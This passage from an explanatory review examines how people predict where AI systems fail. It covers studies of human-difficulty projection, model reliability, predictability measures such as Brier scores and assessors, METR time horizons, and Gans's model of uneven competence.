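where λ runs from 0 for someone who doesn't project at all to 1 for someone who relies entirely on human difficulty. With λ above 0, a person who sees an AI fail at something easy for humans will conclude too much about its other abilities. One of Vafa and colleagues' examples fits this account. BERT predicted that people would seldom change their minds about a model's chemistry after it answered a basic question about color correctly, but that they would be more likely to do so if it got that question wrong.

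Dreyfuss and Raux tested their model with 414 multiple-choice math problems from an international school assessment. They measured human difficulty by the share of adults who got each problem wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 (the August 2023 version) got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and it failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty. Participants then predicted how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person had done on particular problems. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 points higher, participants' predictions were 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. They expected ChatGPT to differ from people, but they still relied on human difficulty, which was almost unrelated to ChatGPT's results. After seeing one result, they also reacted more strongly to failures on easy problems and successes on hard ones, as Dreyfuss and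 Raux's model predicts.

In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave people more chances to learn. They marked problems that were easy for humans as blue and hard ones as green. People got 78% of the blue problems right and 23% of the green ones, while the AI got 66% of each. Participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI, saw how their pick did each time, and then chose one or the other for ten more problems of each color. The best policy was to use people for blue problems and the AI for green ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants found this policy and 34% used the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as an impersonal black box, the figures were 73% and 15%.

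Most participants settled on using the AI for only one color. Full projection predicts that nobody would, because someone who sees the AI do better on hard problems should conclude that it is better at easy ones too. The colors probably helped participants by marking in advance where the AI was strong and where it was weak, which nothing does in ordinary use.

Projection can also affect how people interpret a wrong answer. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents mistakes made by Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions. The mistakes were about equally useless to the person asking, but some were more understandable. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Among parents who saw the more understandable mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot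 over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the less understandable ones. Only 3.3% of the first group (roughly 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (roughly 6) went on to use the chatbot.

Dreyfuss and Raux consider the parents' stronger reaction to strange mistakes an error because Dewey's answers are usually good, but the parents couldn't have known that. If worse chatbots generally make stranger mistakes, it was reasonable to take a strange mistake as a bad sign. An experiment with only one chatbot can't show whether worse chatbots do this.

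### Do models fail where people expect?

Projection misleads people only if the tasks that are hard for AI differ from those that are hard for humans. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) examined this with 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open-source BLOOM. The models added numbers, unscrambled anagrams, named cities near other cities, answered science questions and transformed information, for example by rearranging a schedule. The researchers worded every question in 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million answers. They put the tasks on one scale of difficulty by asking people how likely a human was to fail. The three-letter anagram "efe" scored 18 out of 100, and a sixteen-letter one scored 97.

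Their main measure, *difficulty concordance*, is how close a model comes to getting everything right up to some level of difficulty for humans and everything wrong beyond it. A model with perfect concordance would have a boundary that is very easy to learn, because the boundary has one condition and no exceptions, and it uses a feature that people already pay attention to.

None of the models had a boundary like this. Accuracy fall as tasks became harder for people, with strong correlations in nearly every case, so human difficulty helped predict whether a model would succeed. But the models also failed on easy tasks. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard tasks, and the researchers found only one broad area where it was almost always right, science questions of low to medium difficulty. People who expected fewer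 errors on easy tasks would have been right about most of these models, but would still have missed errors if they stopped checking easy answers.

Models trained to follow instructions or trained with human feedback were more accurate than the raw versions but had lower concordance. Lower concordance doesn't by itself make a model worse to use. A model that fails on 5% of tasks at every level of difficulty has low concordance, while one that fails on every task in the harder half has perfect concordance. Most people would prefer the first model unless errors were extremely harmful.

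Zhou and colleagues also counted how often models avoided a question, either by declining it or by producing something that wasn't an answer. The trained models avoided far fewer questions than the raw ones and gave wrong answers more often. In GPT-4, avoidance almost disappeared. Much of the raw models' avoidance was accidental, since they often produced text unrelated to the question. But users can see immediately that an irrelevant reply is a failure, while a plausible wrong answer gives them no such warning. Avoidance also rarely rose as fast as errors as tasks got harder, so getting an answer was a poor sign that the question was within the model's competence.

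People couldn't make up for this by checking the answers. Participants were asked to judge whether models' outputs were correct, and could say they were unsure. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions or to anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, both of which are simple to verify. In the other areas, they could tell which questions were hard but still accepted wrong answers too often for the researchers to call any range of difficulty safe. Most participants weren't experts, and a chemist would presumably catch more of the chemistry errors.

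The results seem to conflict with those of Dreyfuss and Raux, who found no relationship between ChatGPT's accuracy and how hard the problems were for people. The most likely explanation is that the *Nature* study used a wider range of tasks. Its additions ran from one digit to a hundred, and people and models both do worse on the long ones. School math problems vary much less in length, and what makes one harder than another for an adult, such as a half-forgotten rule about fractions, may not affect a language model. People's sense of difficulty may therefore help them tell very easy tasks from very hard ones but be much less useful for choosing between similar ones.

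Several experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) praised the study but questioned how far it applied to newer systems. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted that the models dated from 2023 because *Nature* had published the study more than a year after receiving it. He tried some of its questions on o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, and found that it did much better on problems GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia pointed out that anagrams, additions and geography are particularly hard for language models and that few people use the models for such tasks.

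Zhou and colleagues responded to the first point with dozens of examples from newer models. In one, o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" when the answer was "yummy". The examples show that the mismatch still existed in late 2024, but not how common it was, because the researchers picked them to illustrate it. Universitat Politècnica de València's press release about the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's 2022 prediction that the mismatch might shrink over time.

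### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Vafa and colleagues' survey, or the full *Nature* study, with models from 2025 or 2026. But several studies have examined whether newer models fail on the same questions as people. The closest to the *Nature* study is *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026), which used 339 math questions from South Korea's college entrance exam. Public data from hundreds of thousands of test takers show what share of students got each question wrong. These error rates measure difficulty more reliably than people's guesses, but users who expect AI to fail on the questions people find hard can only guess how hard a question is.

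With long reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1 got 93.2% of the questions right, Claude Opus 4.5 got 87.6% and Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4%. Park and colleagues measured how much each model's error rate rose with the students' error rate. For weaker models using reasoning, and for leading models without it, the two rose at about the same rate. For leading models with reasoning, the model's error rate rose by less than 0.4 points for each one-point rise in the students'. This is partly because a model that makes almost no errors can't make many more on hard questions than on easy ones. Gemini's 0.6% error rate amounts to about two questions out of 339, too few to show a pattern.

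The students' error rates explained 27% of the variation between questions in the models' average accuracy when the models answered without reasoning, and 18% when they reasoned. How hard a question is for people therefore gives some information about where these models fail, but most of the variation has other causes. Reasoning also introduced a few errors on easier questions. On 11 of 204 such questions, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B was usually right when it answered immediately and usually wrong when it reasoned first.

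Models with similar accuracy could also improve on different questions. Park and colleagues looked at where reasoning did most to close the gap between each model and the students. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning narrowed the gap mainly on the questions students found hardest, while for the earlier Sonnet 4 it helped slightly more on the easy ones. Because they measured improvement, their result doesn't directly show where the remaining errors are.

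Outside math, models' errors can be more like people's. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models questions about everyday cause and effect, and found that people and models tended to get the same ones wrong. The most accurate models resembled people less, however. People got 71% right, while GPT-5.2 got 87% and DeepSeek-R1 got 90%, and human accuracy on each question was a poorer guide to how these two did on it. If this pattern is general, people's intuitions about difficulty will become less useful for predicting errors as models improve, although there will also be fewer errors.

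*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that models and people made similar kinds of mistakes on puzzles made of colored grids. This similarity is less useful for deciding what to delegate to a model, because someone can know what kinds of mistakes it makes without knowing which puzzles it will get wrong.

People make different mistakes from each other, so a comparison with AI has to account for how much they differ. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, measured this for object recognition. They used pictures that earlier researchers had distorted, for example by blurring them or reducing the contrast, and grouped the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy. They then measured how often two people, or a person and a model, failed on the same pictures. Models that learn from both images and text came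 closest to people overall, but no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. They didn't test language tasks, but the results show one reason people are better placed to predict another person's errors than a machine's.

The tasks on which models do unexpectedly well or badly also change quickly. Models failed at simple additions in the *Nature* study, but in *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 language models averaged 100% on addition while doing badly at counting zeros in a picture. A user who learned in 2023 not to trust language models with sums would now be avoiding a task the models do well.

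Models could help by warning users about questions that look easy to people but are hard for the model. To do that, a model would need to estimate what people find easy, and *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models do this poorly. The correlation between estimated difficulty and students' actual difficulty was 0.44 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for the newer GPT-5. The models' estimates agreed with each other more closely than with the students' results, so asking a second model would not have corrected the first one's mistakes.

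## Measuring how learnable a system is

Developers who want to make a system's failures easier to anticipate need a way to tell whether a change has helped. Average accuracy can't show this, because it can be the same for a system that fails only on tasks with tables and a system that fails at random. A measure of learnability has to score predictions about the system as well as the system's answers.

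### Unpredictability and the Brier score

In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a system's *unpredictability* is the lowest average penalty that any predictor from a chosen family can reach when it forecasts the system's results:

Q = min over p̂ in F of E[S(p̂(x), v)]

Here x is a task, and v is 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails. A predictor p̂ assigns each task a probability of success, S is the penalty for that probability given the outcome v, F is the family of predictors, and E is the average over tasks.

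The penalty should be a *proper scoring rule*, which means that predictors do best on average by stating the probability they believe. One such rule is the *Brier score*, (p̂ − v)². Someone who states 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the system succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. When the true chance of success is 80%, the average penalty for stating q is (q − 0.8)² + 0.16. It is lowest when q is 80%, where it is still 0.16.

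This is system B's score, since nobody can do better than stating 80% for every task. For system A, a predictor that checks for tables can state 0% or 100% and always be right, so A's score is 0. But a predictor that can't tell whether a task involves a table would also score 0.16 on A.

A system that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 0, because a predictor can make the same forecast every time. High accuracy also lowers the score, even when nobody can tell which tasks the system will get wrong. For example, a system that fails at random on 1% of tasks scores 0.0099. Developers should therefore report unpredictability alongside accuracy. To compare systems with different accuracy, they can use a *skill score*, 1 − Brier / (a(1 − a)), where a is the system's accuracy. It is 0 for a predictor that always forecasts the system's average accuracy and 1 for a perfect predictor.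 With the best predictors, system A gets 1, and both system B and the 99% accurate system get 0.

The *validity envelope* is the largest part of the task population where expected success is at least ω and the prediction penalty is at most σ. If a user requires ω = 100% and σ = 0, system A's envelope is the four-fifths of tasks without tables. System B has no envelope at that standard, because the user can't identify any group of tasks where it always succeeds. If the user accepts ω = 80% and σ = 0.16, B's envelope covers all tasks.

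### Who is predicting?

A system's unpredictability score depends on the family of predictors, F. If F includes every possible program, any system that always gives the same answer to the same question scores zero, because one of those programs reproduces its answers exactly. The score is therefore informative only when F is limited.

One way to limit the family is to restrict the number of features a predictor can use. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes work by Burnell and colleagues on a competition in which AI agents had to find rewards in a simulated arena. Using each agent's average success as the forecast gave a Brier score of 0.176. A trained program that also used every recorded feature of the task lowered the score to 0.148, and one that used only three (the reward's size, its distance and its position along one axis) lowered it to 0.154. Three features therefore gave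 nearly four-fifths of the improvement. Such a comparison is a practical way to measure parsimony in a real system, where nobody can write down the boundary's rule in advance.

But a boundary that is simple for a trained program may be too hard for a person to learn from twenty examples. The program can learn from thousands of results and weigh features that people wouldn't notice. Measuring learnability for users therefore requires predictions from people, or from a model of people that researchers have checked against real ones. Vafa and colleagues used an early model of this kind, a BERT predictor, to calculate weighted generalized accuracy. Such a model would let developers test every new version cheaply, but they would still have to recheck it against people regularly, because users' expectations change as they gain experience with AI.

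### Machine predictors

An *assessor* is a separate model that predicts whether an AI system will succeed at a given task. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) tested assessors for 41 language models, including three versions of GPT-4o. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 exam-style questions, and tested them on another part and on 5,761 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The assessors saw a numerical representation of each question's text but not the model's answer, so they were in a similar position to a user deciding whether to ask the model.

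The researchers scored each model together with its assessor, using an *accuracy-rejection curve*. The curve shows the model's accuracy on the remaining tasks as the assessor rejects a growing share, starting with those where it predicts success is least likely. For system A, a good assessor would reject the tables first, and accuracy would climb from 80% to 100% once it had rejected a fifth of the tasks. System B's curve would stay flat at 80%. The *predictably valid region* is the share of tasks left once errors fall to a level the user can tolerate. With a tolerance of 5%, it would be 80% of tasks for system A and none for system B.

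Most of the assessors did little better than chance, and some did worse. The best had an AUC of about 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The predictably valid regions were fairly large when the tolerance was 20%, but this was partly because the best model already got 75% of the questions right. They shrank drastically at tolerances of 10% and 5%. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, which the assessors had not trained on.

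These results don't prove that the models' failures were irregular. Unpredictability is the score of the best possible predictor, and an experiment can only measure the predictors it tried. Assessors have also done better on narrower work. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports that one assessor for GPT-3, used for reformatting messy data, could have avoided 46% of failures by rejecting the least promising cases, while losing only 1.5% of the correct answers.

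### A public test of human predictions

In *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, Carlini (2023) invited visitors to his website to state the probability that GPT-4 would correctly answer each of 28 questions. The questions ranged from naming the capital of France to choosing a chess move. The game used the log score, another proper scoring rule. This score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so lower is better. A player who answered 50% every time would score 0.69.

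Carlini's results page lists the average player's score on each of the 28 questions. That score was worse than 0.69, the score for answering 50%, on 26 of them, and the mean was about 1.40. Players would therefore have done better, on average, by answering 50% every time.

The players may still have known something about GPT-4, because the log score penalizes overconfidence severely. Suppose a player states 99.9% or 0.1% on every question and is on the right side of 50% four times out of five. The average log score would be 1.38, about twice as bad as always stating 50%. The same player's Brier score would be 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 for always stating 50%. Both scoring rules are proper, but they rank this player differently against someone who always states 50%. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe people in this game as marginally better than random guessing, which could be true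 of how often they were on the right side of 50%.

The game also used a small, varied set of questions about the launch version of GPT-4. Carlini warns that newer models probably behave very differently. The game mostly measured what players already believed. To measure learning, researchers would have to give people experience with a system and find out how much their predictions improve.

### Comparing measures of human learning

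Suppose a newcomer expects both system A and system B to succeed 80% of the time on every task, and therefore delegates everything. With the Marvin game's payoffs, three measures would change as follows once the person had learned all there was to learn:

| Measure | System A, before and after | System B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of success or failure | 80%, then 100% | 80%, then 80% |
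| Brier score | 0.16, then 0 | 0.16, then 0.16 |
| Regret per task | 3.2 cents, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

*Regret* is the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what the person earned. It is the measure closest to what users care about, but system B's regret is zero from the start because there is no better policy to discover. Regret also changes with the payoffs, so the same person could appear to learn quickly in one study and slowly in another. The share of correct predictions is easier to explain, but it ignores how sure people are. If someone's confidence in a wrong answer falls from 90% to 55%, their Brier score improves but their share of correct predictions stays the same.

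Researchers could instead count how many examples people need before, say, 90% of their predictions are right. But someone who assumes that a 95% accurate system always succeeds would pass this test without seeing any examples, while nobody would pass it for system B. A target based on the skill score would avoid the first problem. They would still need to report how many people never reached the target, since averaging only over those who did would make the boundary look easier to learn than it is.

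Tests of transfer show what people have learned. Someone who has seen system A fail on a tax table might conclude that it is bad at tax or that it is bad at tables. Asking them to predict how it will do on a railway timetable and on a tax question without a table would show which conclusion they drew. If people's predictions improve only for tasks that closely resemble the examples they saw, they will have to learn the boundary again for each new use.

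### Task length as a description of the boundary

The best-known attempt to describe AI competence with a single feature is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model:

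P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are getting harder to measure.

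A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so a rule such as "it can do tasks of up to an hour" would be easy to remember but would make the boundary seem much sharper than it is. Kwa and colleagues found that models' horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If the ratio is five, a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% success succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks and, by the symmetry of the curve, 20% of five-hour tasks. Between those lengths, a user who knows only how long a task is remains quite uncertain whether the model will succeed. With the Marvin game's payoffs, delegating breaks even at 80% success, so a user gains on average only by delegating tasks shorter than 12 minutes to this model.

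In METR's data, task length accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks in the success rate averaged across models. Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to each model, so this figure doesn't show how well length predicts whether a particular model will complete a particular task. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks of the same length vary widely in how difficult they are for models.

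In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Task length predicted difficulty well overall, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. When a system attempted the same task repeatedly, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would have been about 60% if length determined the chance of success and each attempt were independent, so other features of the tasks must matter. Someone who knew those features could make better predictions, but users may not be able to see them.

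Outside software, task length explains much less of the variation in AI success. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate more than 60,000 answers from 41 language models to written tasks from a wide range of jobs. They judged 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits. A task that took people ten times as long was only about 6.6 percentage points less likely to get such an answer, and length had no statistically significant effect in roughly half of the job families. Suppose half of a user's tasks take one hour and half take ten, with success rates 6.6 points apart and an average of 60%. Knowing each task's length would improve the best possible Brier score only from 0.240 to 0.239.

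These tasks were self-contained, and the models were told to answer in at most 700 words, so the study provides little evidence about long projects where an AI agent uses files and tools. Benchmarks may overstate the competence boundary on such projects. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that benchmark-based horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

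Other task features could improve on length as a predictor of failure. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment, than on tidier tasks of the same length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A rule that combines length with difficulty of checking might work better than one based on length alone, and users can often judge both before they delegate.

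Users may still judge a task's length differently from METR. On a set of METR's software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and models' success matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A maintainer who thinks of a fix as a ten-minute job might therefore expect the model to succeed, when its chance of success is closer to that for a two-hour task.

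### A protocol and how to game it

To test learnability directly, an outside evaluator could draw several hundred tasks at random from those the system's intended users give it, and run the system several times on each. The result would apply only to the population the tasks came from, and METR (2026) saw the importance of defining that population when it revised its own task suite. The evaluator would then set aside some tasks for testing, including all the tasks of a few kinds, so that participants would not see those kinds during training.

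The participants should be people like the system's users. One group would see 20 randomly chosen tasks, the system's answers and whether each was right. A control group would learn only the system's average accuracy. Both groups would then estimate the system's chance of success on each of 40 new tasks before seeing its answers. The evaluator would pay them according to their Brier scores, which avoids the Marvin game's weak incentives. The control group is necessary because examples teach people both how often a system fails and where it fails, and only knowing where it fails helps them choose between tasks.

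Suppose the system is 80% accurate, the control group scores 0.16 and the group that saw examples scores 0.10. The evaluator would report that the system is 80% accurate and that 20 examples removed 38% of people's remaining uncertainty about where it succeeds. Unfamiliar kinds of task would get a separate figure. Repeating the test with 5 and 80 examples would show how quickly people learn. Training an assessor on thousands of results would help explain a poor score. If the assessor reached 0.04 while people stayed at 0.15, the failures would have a pattern that people were missing. If both stayed near 0.16, there might be no pattern to teach.

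The protocol works less well for very reliable systems. Someone who sees 20 random results from a system that fails on 1% of tasks has an 82% chance of seeing no failures. The evaluator could show extra failures and tell participants the true rate, but the test would then measure how learnable the boundary is with help, which most users don't get.

A developer who controlled the test could improve the score without improving the system. Handpicked examples would teach participants more than the random ones that users encounter. Adding obviously easy tasks would also improve the score. If half the test consisted of questions that everyone knew the system could answer, a Brier score of 0.16 on the other half would average out to 0.08 overall. The outside evaluator should therefore choose both the examples and the test tasks.

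Developers could also train a system on the test tasks or on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* notes that public descriptions of METR's tasks reveal which skills matter most at particular task lengths, and suggests that training on cybersecurity contests would raise a model's horizon. Keeping tasks private makes this harder. According to METR (2026), about 15% of its tasks are public, and most models have similar 50% horizons with or without them. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40% without the public tasks, which METR attributes to seemingly legitimate high scores on one group of research problems. The drop shows how much a few public tasks can affect a result, but it isn't evidence of cheating.

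Making a system fail on purpose would also make it more predictable. Suppose a fifth of a system's tasks involve tables, and it gets half of those right and everything else right. It is 90% accurate, and its best possible Brier score is 0.05. If the developer makes it fail on every table, its best possible Brier score drops to 0 and its accuracy drops to 80%. For someone who loses 16 cents on each wrong answer and knows about the tables, the two versions are worth the same, because neither is worth using on tables. Someone who can easily check answers and discard the wrong ones would get ten fewer right answers per hundred tasks from the second version.

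## Why competence is uneven and what scale does to it

The leading models are improving very quickly, and if they were about to get everything right, developers would not need to measure competence boundaries or teach them to users. Whether improvement alone will solve the problem depends on why competence is uneven. Gans offers a detailed theory, an economic model in which some unevenness remains after any amount of scaling, meaning more data, computing power and engineering effort.

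### Known points and the gaps between them

In this model, tasks lie along a line, and the correct answer to each task is a number. The AI has the exact answer at scattered points on the line. Everywhere else, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line between the two nearest points. The correct answers wander randomly between those points (a process called Brownian motion), so they can stray further from the straight line when the gap is longer. In a gap of length X, a task that lies a fraction t of the way across has an expected squared error of

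X · t(1 − t)

This is zero at the ends of the gap and X/4 in the middle, and it averages X/6.

Gans compares the known points to pylons that hold up a bridge. Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 meters and 8 meters, so the average span is 5 meters. Someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under the walker is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*. A walker who can tolerate an average of 6 meters would wrongly think the bridge safe based on the 5-meter average.

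The same reasoning gives the AI's average error. If λ is the number of known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ. The coefficient of variation, CV, measures how uneven the gaps are, and equals their standard deviation divided by their average. A randomly chosen task lies in a gap of average length (1 + CV²)/λ, so the expected error is

(1 + CV²) / (6λ)

On the bridge, the standard deviation is 3 meters, which makes CV 0.6 and the expected error 1.36 × 5 / 6 = 1.13.

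In the main version of the model, the known points fall at random, so CV is 1 and the expected error is 1/(3λ). If a developer could space the same number of points evenly, CV would be 0 and the error would halve to 1/(6λ). Doubling the number of random points would also halve it. Filling in the AI's knowledge more evenly can therefore reduce the expected error as much as doubling the amount of knowledge.

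Using the AI on a task is worth 1 − error/q and not using it is worth 0, where q is the error at which the two options are equally good. This threshold is high when mistakes do little harm and low when they do a lot. A user who can't see where the known points are has to use the AI for every task or for none. Using it for every task is worthwhile only if q is at least (1 + CV²)/(6λ), which is 1/(3λ) when coverage is random.

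A benchmark with one question from each gap would give an error of 1/(6λ), half of what this user would experience under random coverage. Gans shows that a company relying on such a benchmark might adopt a tool that leaves its workers worse off on average. The benchmark understates the error because of how it picks its questions, and one that sampled users' real tasks would avoid the problem.

The inspection paradox also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, but training data may be densest on the subjects people ask about most. If 80% of a walker's steps fell on the short spans, the average span underfoot would be 3.2 meters, and the bridge would feel safer than its average span suggests. The paradox therefore probably describes people with unusual tasks better than people with common ones.

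### What scaling changes

Gans treats scaling as adding more known points at random. The gaps shrink, and the error never rises on any task, but CV stays at 1, so by this measure relative unevenness doesn't change. If the bridge had twice as many pylons, its spans would be 1 and 4 meters, and the long ones would still make up 80% of the walk.

This conclusion depends on where the new points go. An extra pylon in the middle of the 8-meter span would lower the bridge's expected error from 1.13 to 0.60, while one in the middle of the 2-meter span would lower it only to 1.10. Both improvements would raise the score equally on a benchmark with one question per span. Developers who look for clusters of failures and train on them are trying to split the longest gaps, and if they succeed, competence becomes more even as it grows.

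Relative unevenness isn't the main concern for someone whose tolerance for error stays the same. Suppose coverage is random and a user who can't see the known points just breaks even. By Gans's formulas, the error is then above q on about 38% of tasks, but on only about 1% with four times as many known points. So the model supports the view that better AI makes the problem disappear, as long as people keep using it for the same things.

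Everything in the model depends on the product of λ and q. If coverage doubles and people respond by delegating tasks on which they can tolerate only half the error, the two changes cancel out. For example, a programmer who used to read every line an AI wrote might start letting it change a live system unsupervised. The theory can't predict how far people will shift toward such tasks, and the claim that scale is enough depends partly on this.

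### Who gains from unevenness

So far, the user has had to accept or reject the AI as a whole. A user with a map showing the error on each task would use the AI only where the error was below q. The table applies Gans's payoffs to three bridges and compares the results for users with and without this map, when q is 1.

| Spans | Average span | Average span under the walker | Expected error | Value without the map | Value with the map |
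|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 meters | 5 meters | 6.8 meters | 1.13 | 0 (not used) | 0.24 |
| 5 and 5 meters | 5 meters | 5 meters | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 1 and 4 meters | 2.5 meters | 3.4 meters | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Without the map, the bridge with spans of 2 and 8 meters is useless, but evening out its spans makes it worth using. With the map, the two bridges are worth almost the same, even though the uneven one has a larger expected error, because the user avoids the middle of the long spans and isn't harmed by the errors there. On the third bridge, the error never rises above q, so the map adds nothing.

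If two systems have the same expected error, a user with a map can do better with the uneven one. Suppose one AI has an error of exactly q on every task, while another has no error on half its tasks and an error of 2q on the rest. Without a map, a user gets an average value of zero from either. With a map, the first AI is still worth nothing, but the second is worth 1 on half its tasks and can be ignored on the others, for an average of 0.5. In general, the value of a task to this user is max(1 − error/q, 0). Raising the error further above q doesn't hurt the user, but every reduction below q helps. Spreading the errors out while keeping their average fixed therefore never lowers the user's average value and can raise it.

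Gans proves the corresponding result for the map itself, which loses value when errors become more even around the same average. For the same reason, system A is worth more than system B to someone who knows about the tables. In both cases, unevenness does harm because users can't see it. The argument assumes that people have an acceptable alternative for the tasks they don't give the AI. If nobody else can do those tasks, they won't get done even with a perfect map.

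The possibility of very large errors strengthens the case for even competence when users have no map of where the AI is reliable. In an extension of the model, Gans adds a penalty that grows with the square of the error, to represent disasters such as lawsuits and safety failures. Users with little at stake then choose the AI with the better average, while those with a lot at stake may prefer one with a slightly worse average but more regular errors, so a single ranking of models by average score can't serve both groups.

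### Learning the map from experience

Most users get no map and have to learn one by trying tasks and checking the results. Gans represents this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that uses the results on some tasks to estimate reliability on similar ones. The user always tests the task they are least sure about. After t tests, the largest remaining uncertainty about any task is at most

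4σ²γ / (t − t₀)

where σ² is the noise in each check, t₀ is the length of an initial period, and γ is the most information that t tests could provide about the whole map. The more complicated the map, the faster γ grows, and the more slowly this bound falls.

Halving the bound takes more tests when tasks can differ in more ways. Under one standard assumption about how smoothly reliability varies (a Matérn kernel with smoothness 1.5), it takes about 2.5 times as many tests if tasks differ along one dimension and about 20 times as many if they differ along ten. This fits the common experience that people learn a narrow, repetitive workflow quickly but struggle with open-ended use.

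Gans's result sets a minimum rate of learning, although Gans calls it a speed limit. Uncertainty will fall at least this fast for someone who tests systematically, and it could fall faster. Ordinary users probably learn more slowly than the bound because they don't test systematically. For example, few people would give an AI the contract they trust it with least just to test it.

This reluctance leads to what Gans calls the *abstention trap*. Suppose a cautious user delegates a task only when even a pessimistic estimate of the error is below q, sees results only for delegated tasks, and draws no conclusions from them about very different tasks. If a new version of the AI improves on those very different tasks, the user will never find out and will not benefit from it. Improvements close to the edge of what they already delegate are more useful, because better-than-expected results there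 make the user more willing to try tasks slightly further out.

The trap is a form of underreliance that scaling can make worse, since the number of tasks people needlessly avoid grows as the AI improves. But people also hear about improvements from colleagues and the news, and free trials let them experiment without paying. The trap should be worst where a failed experiment has serious consequences.

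### Skills that training leaves half-learned

The model assumes the scattered points, so it can't explain why a real system is good at some tasks and bad at others. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) looked for an explanation in small neural networks trained on an artificial game. In each round, the network sees a board on which four weights lie in five slots, and must predict whether the next board's total in slot 1 will be low, middling or high. A high total in slot 1 switches a hidden mode on, a low total switches it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The mode determines the odds for the next board.

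To play well, a network has to add up the weights in slot 1 and remember the mode. A person who could do this could add up the other slots just as easily, but the networks Tsiokos trained solely on the forecasts acquired only the part of the skill that the forecasts required. When Tsiokos used a simple statistical tool to read their internal activity, it recovered the total in slot 1 from 97–98% of boards and the totals in the other slots from only 5–10%.

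The networks' average performance hid serious failures. In ordinary play, their forecasts were almost exactly right. Tsiokos also tested them on sequences in which a low or high board came before as many as eight middling ones. On the worst of these, the forecasts were off by about 25 percentage points, the same error a network would make by getting the mode wrong. A middling board comes up a quarter of the time, so the chance that eight given boards are all middling is about 1 in 65,000, and failures on sequences that rare have almost no effect on an average.

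The networks also misread some individual boards, mostly those with totals close to the cutoffs between low, middling and high. Feeding a network's own learned totals into its forecasts reduced these misreadings by a factor of 1.3 to 17. Supplying perfect totals helped more. Networks then misread at most two boards when each total was given as a separate category, but between 10 and 317 when it was given as a number. Some forecasting failures remained even with perfect totals. A single further training step on the forecasts could also spoil a component that had been adding perfectly.

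These networks were tiny and played one game, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way. If they do, seeing an AI use a skill successfully is weak evidence that it has the whole skill. The gaps would also be less random than in the economic model. They would be in the parts of a skill that training did not require, and more training of the same kind might never fill them.

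### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

A map of an AI's errors is most useful if the errors stay put, but a language model's errors can come and go between attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is random in this sense. They split the error on each task into bias, which is how far the model's average behavior is from the right answer, and variance, which is how much its behavior changes between attempts:

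error = bias² + variance

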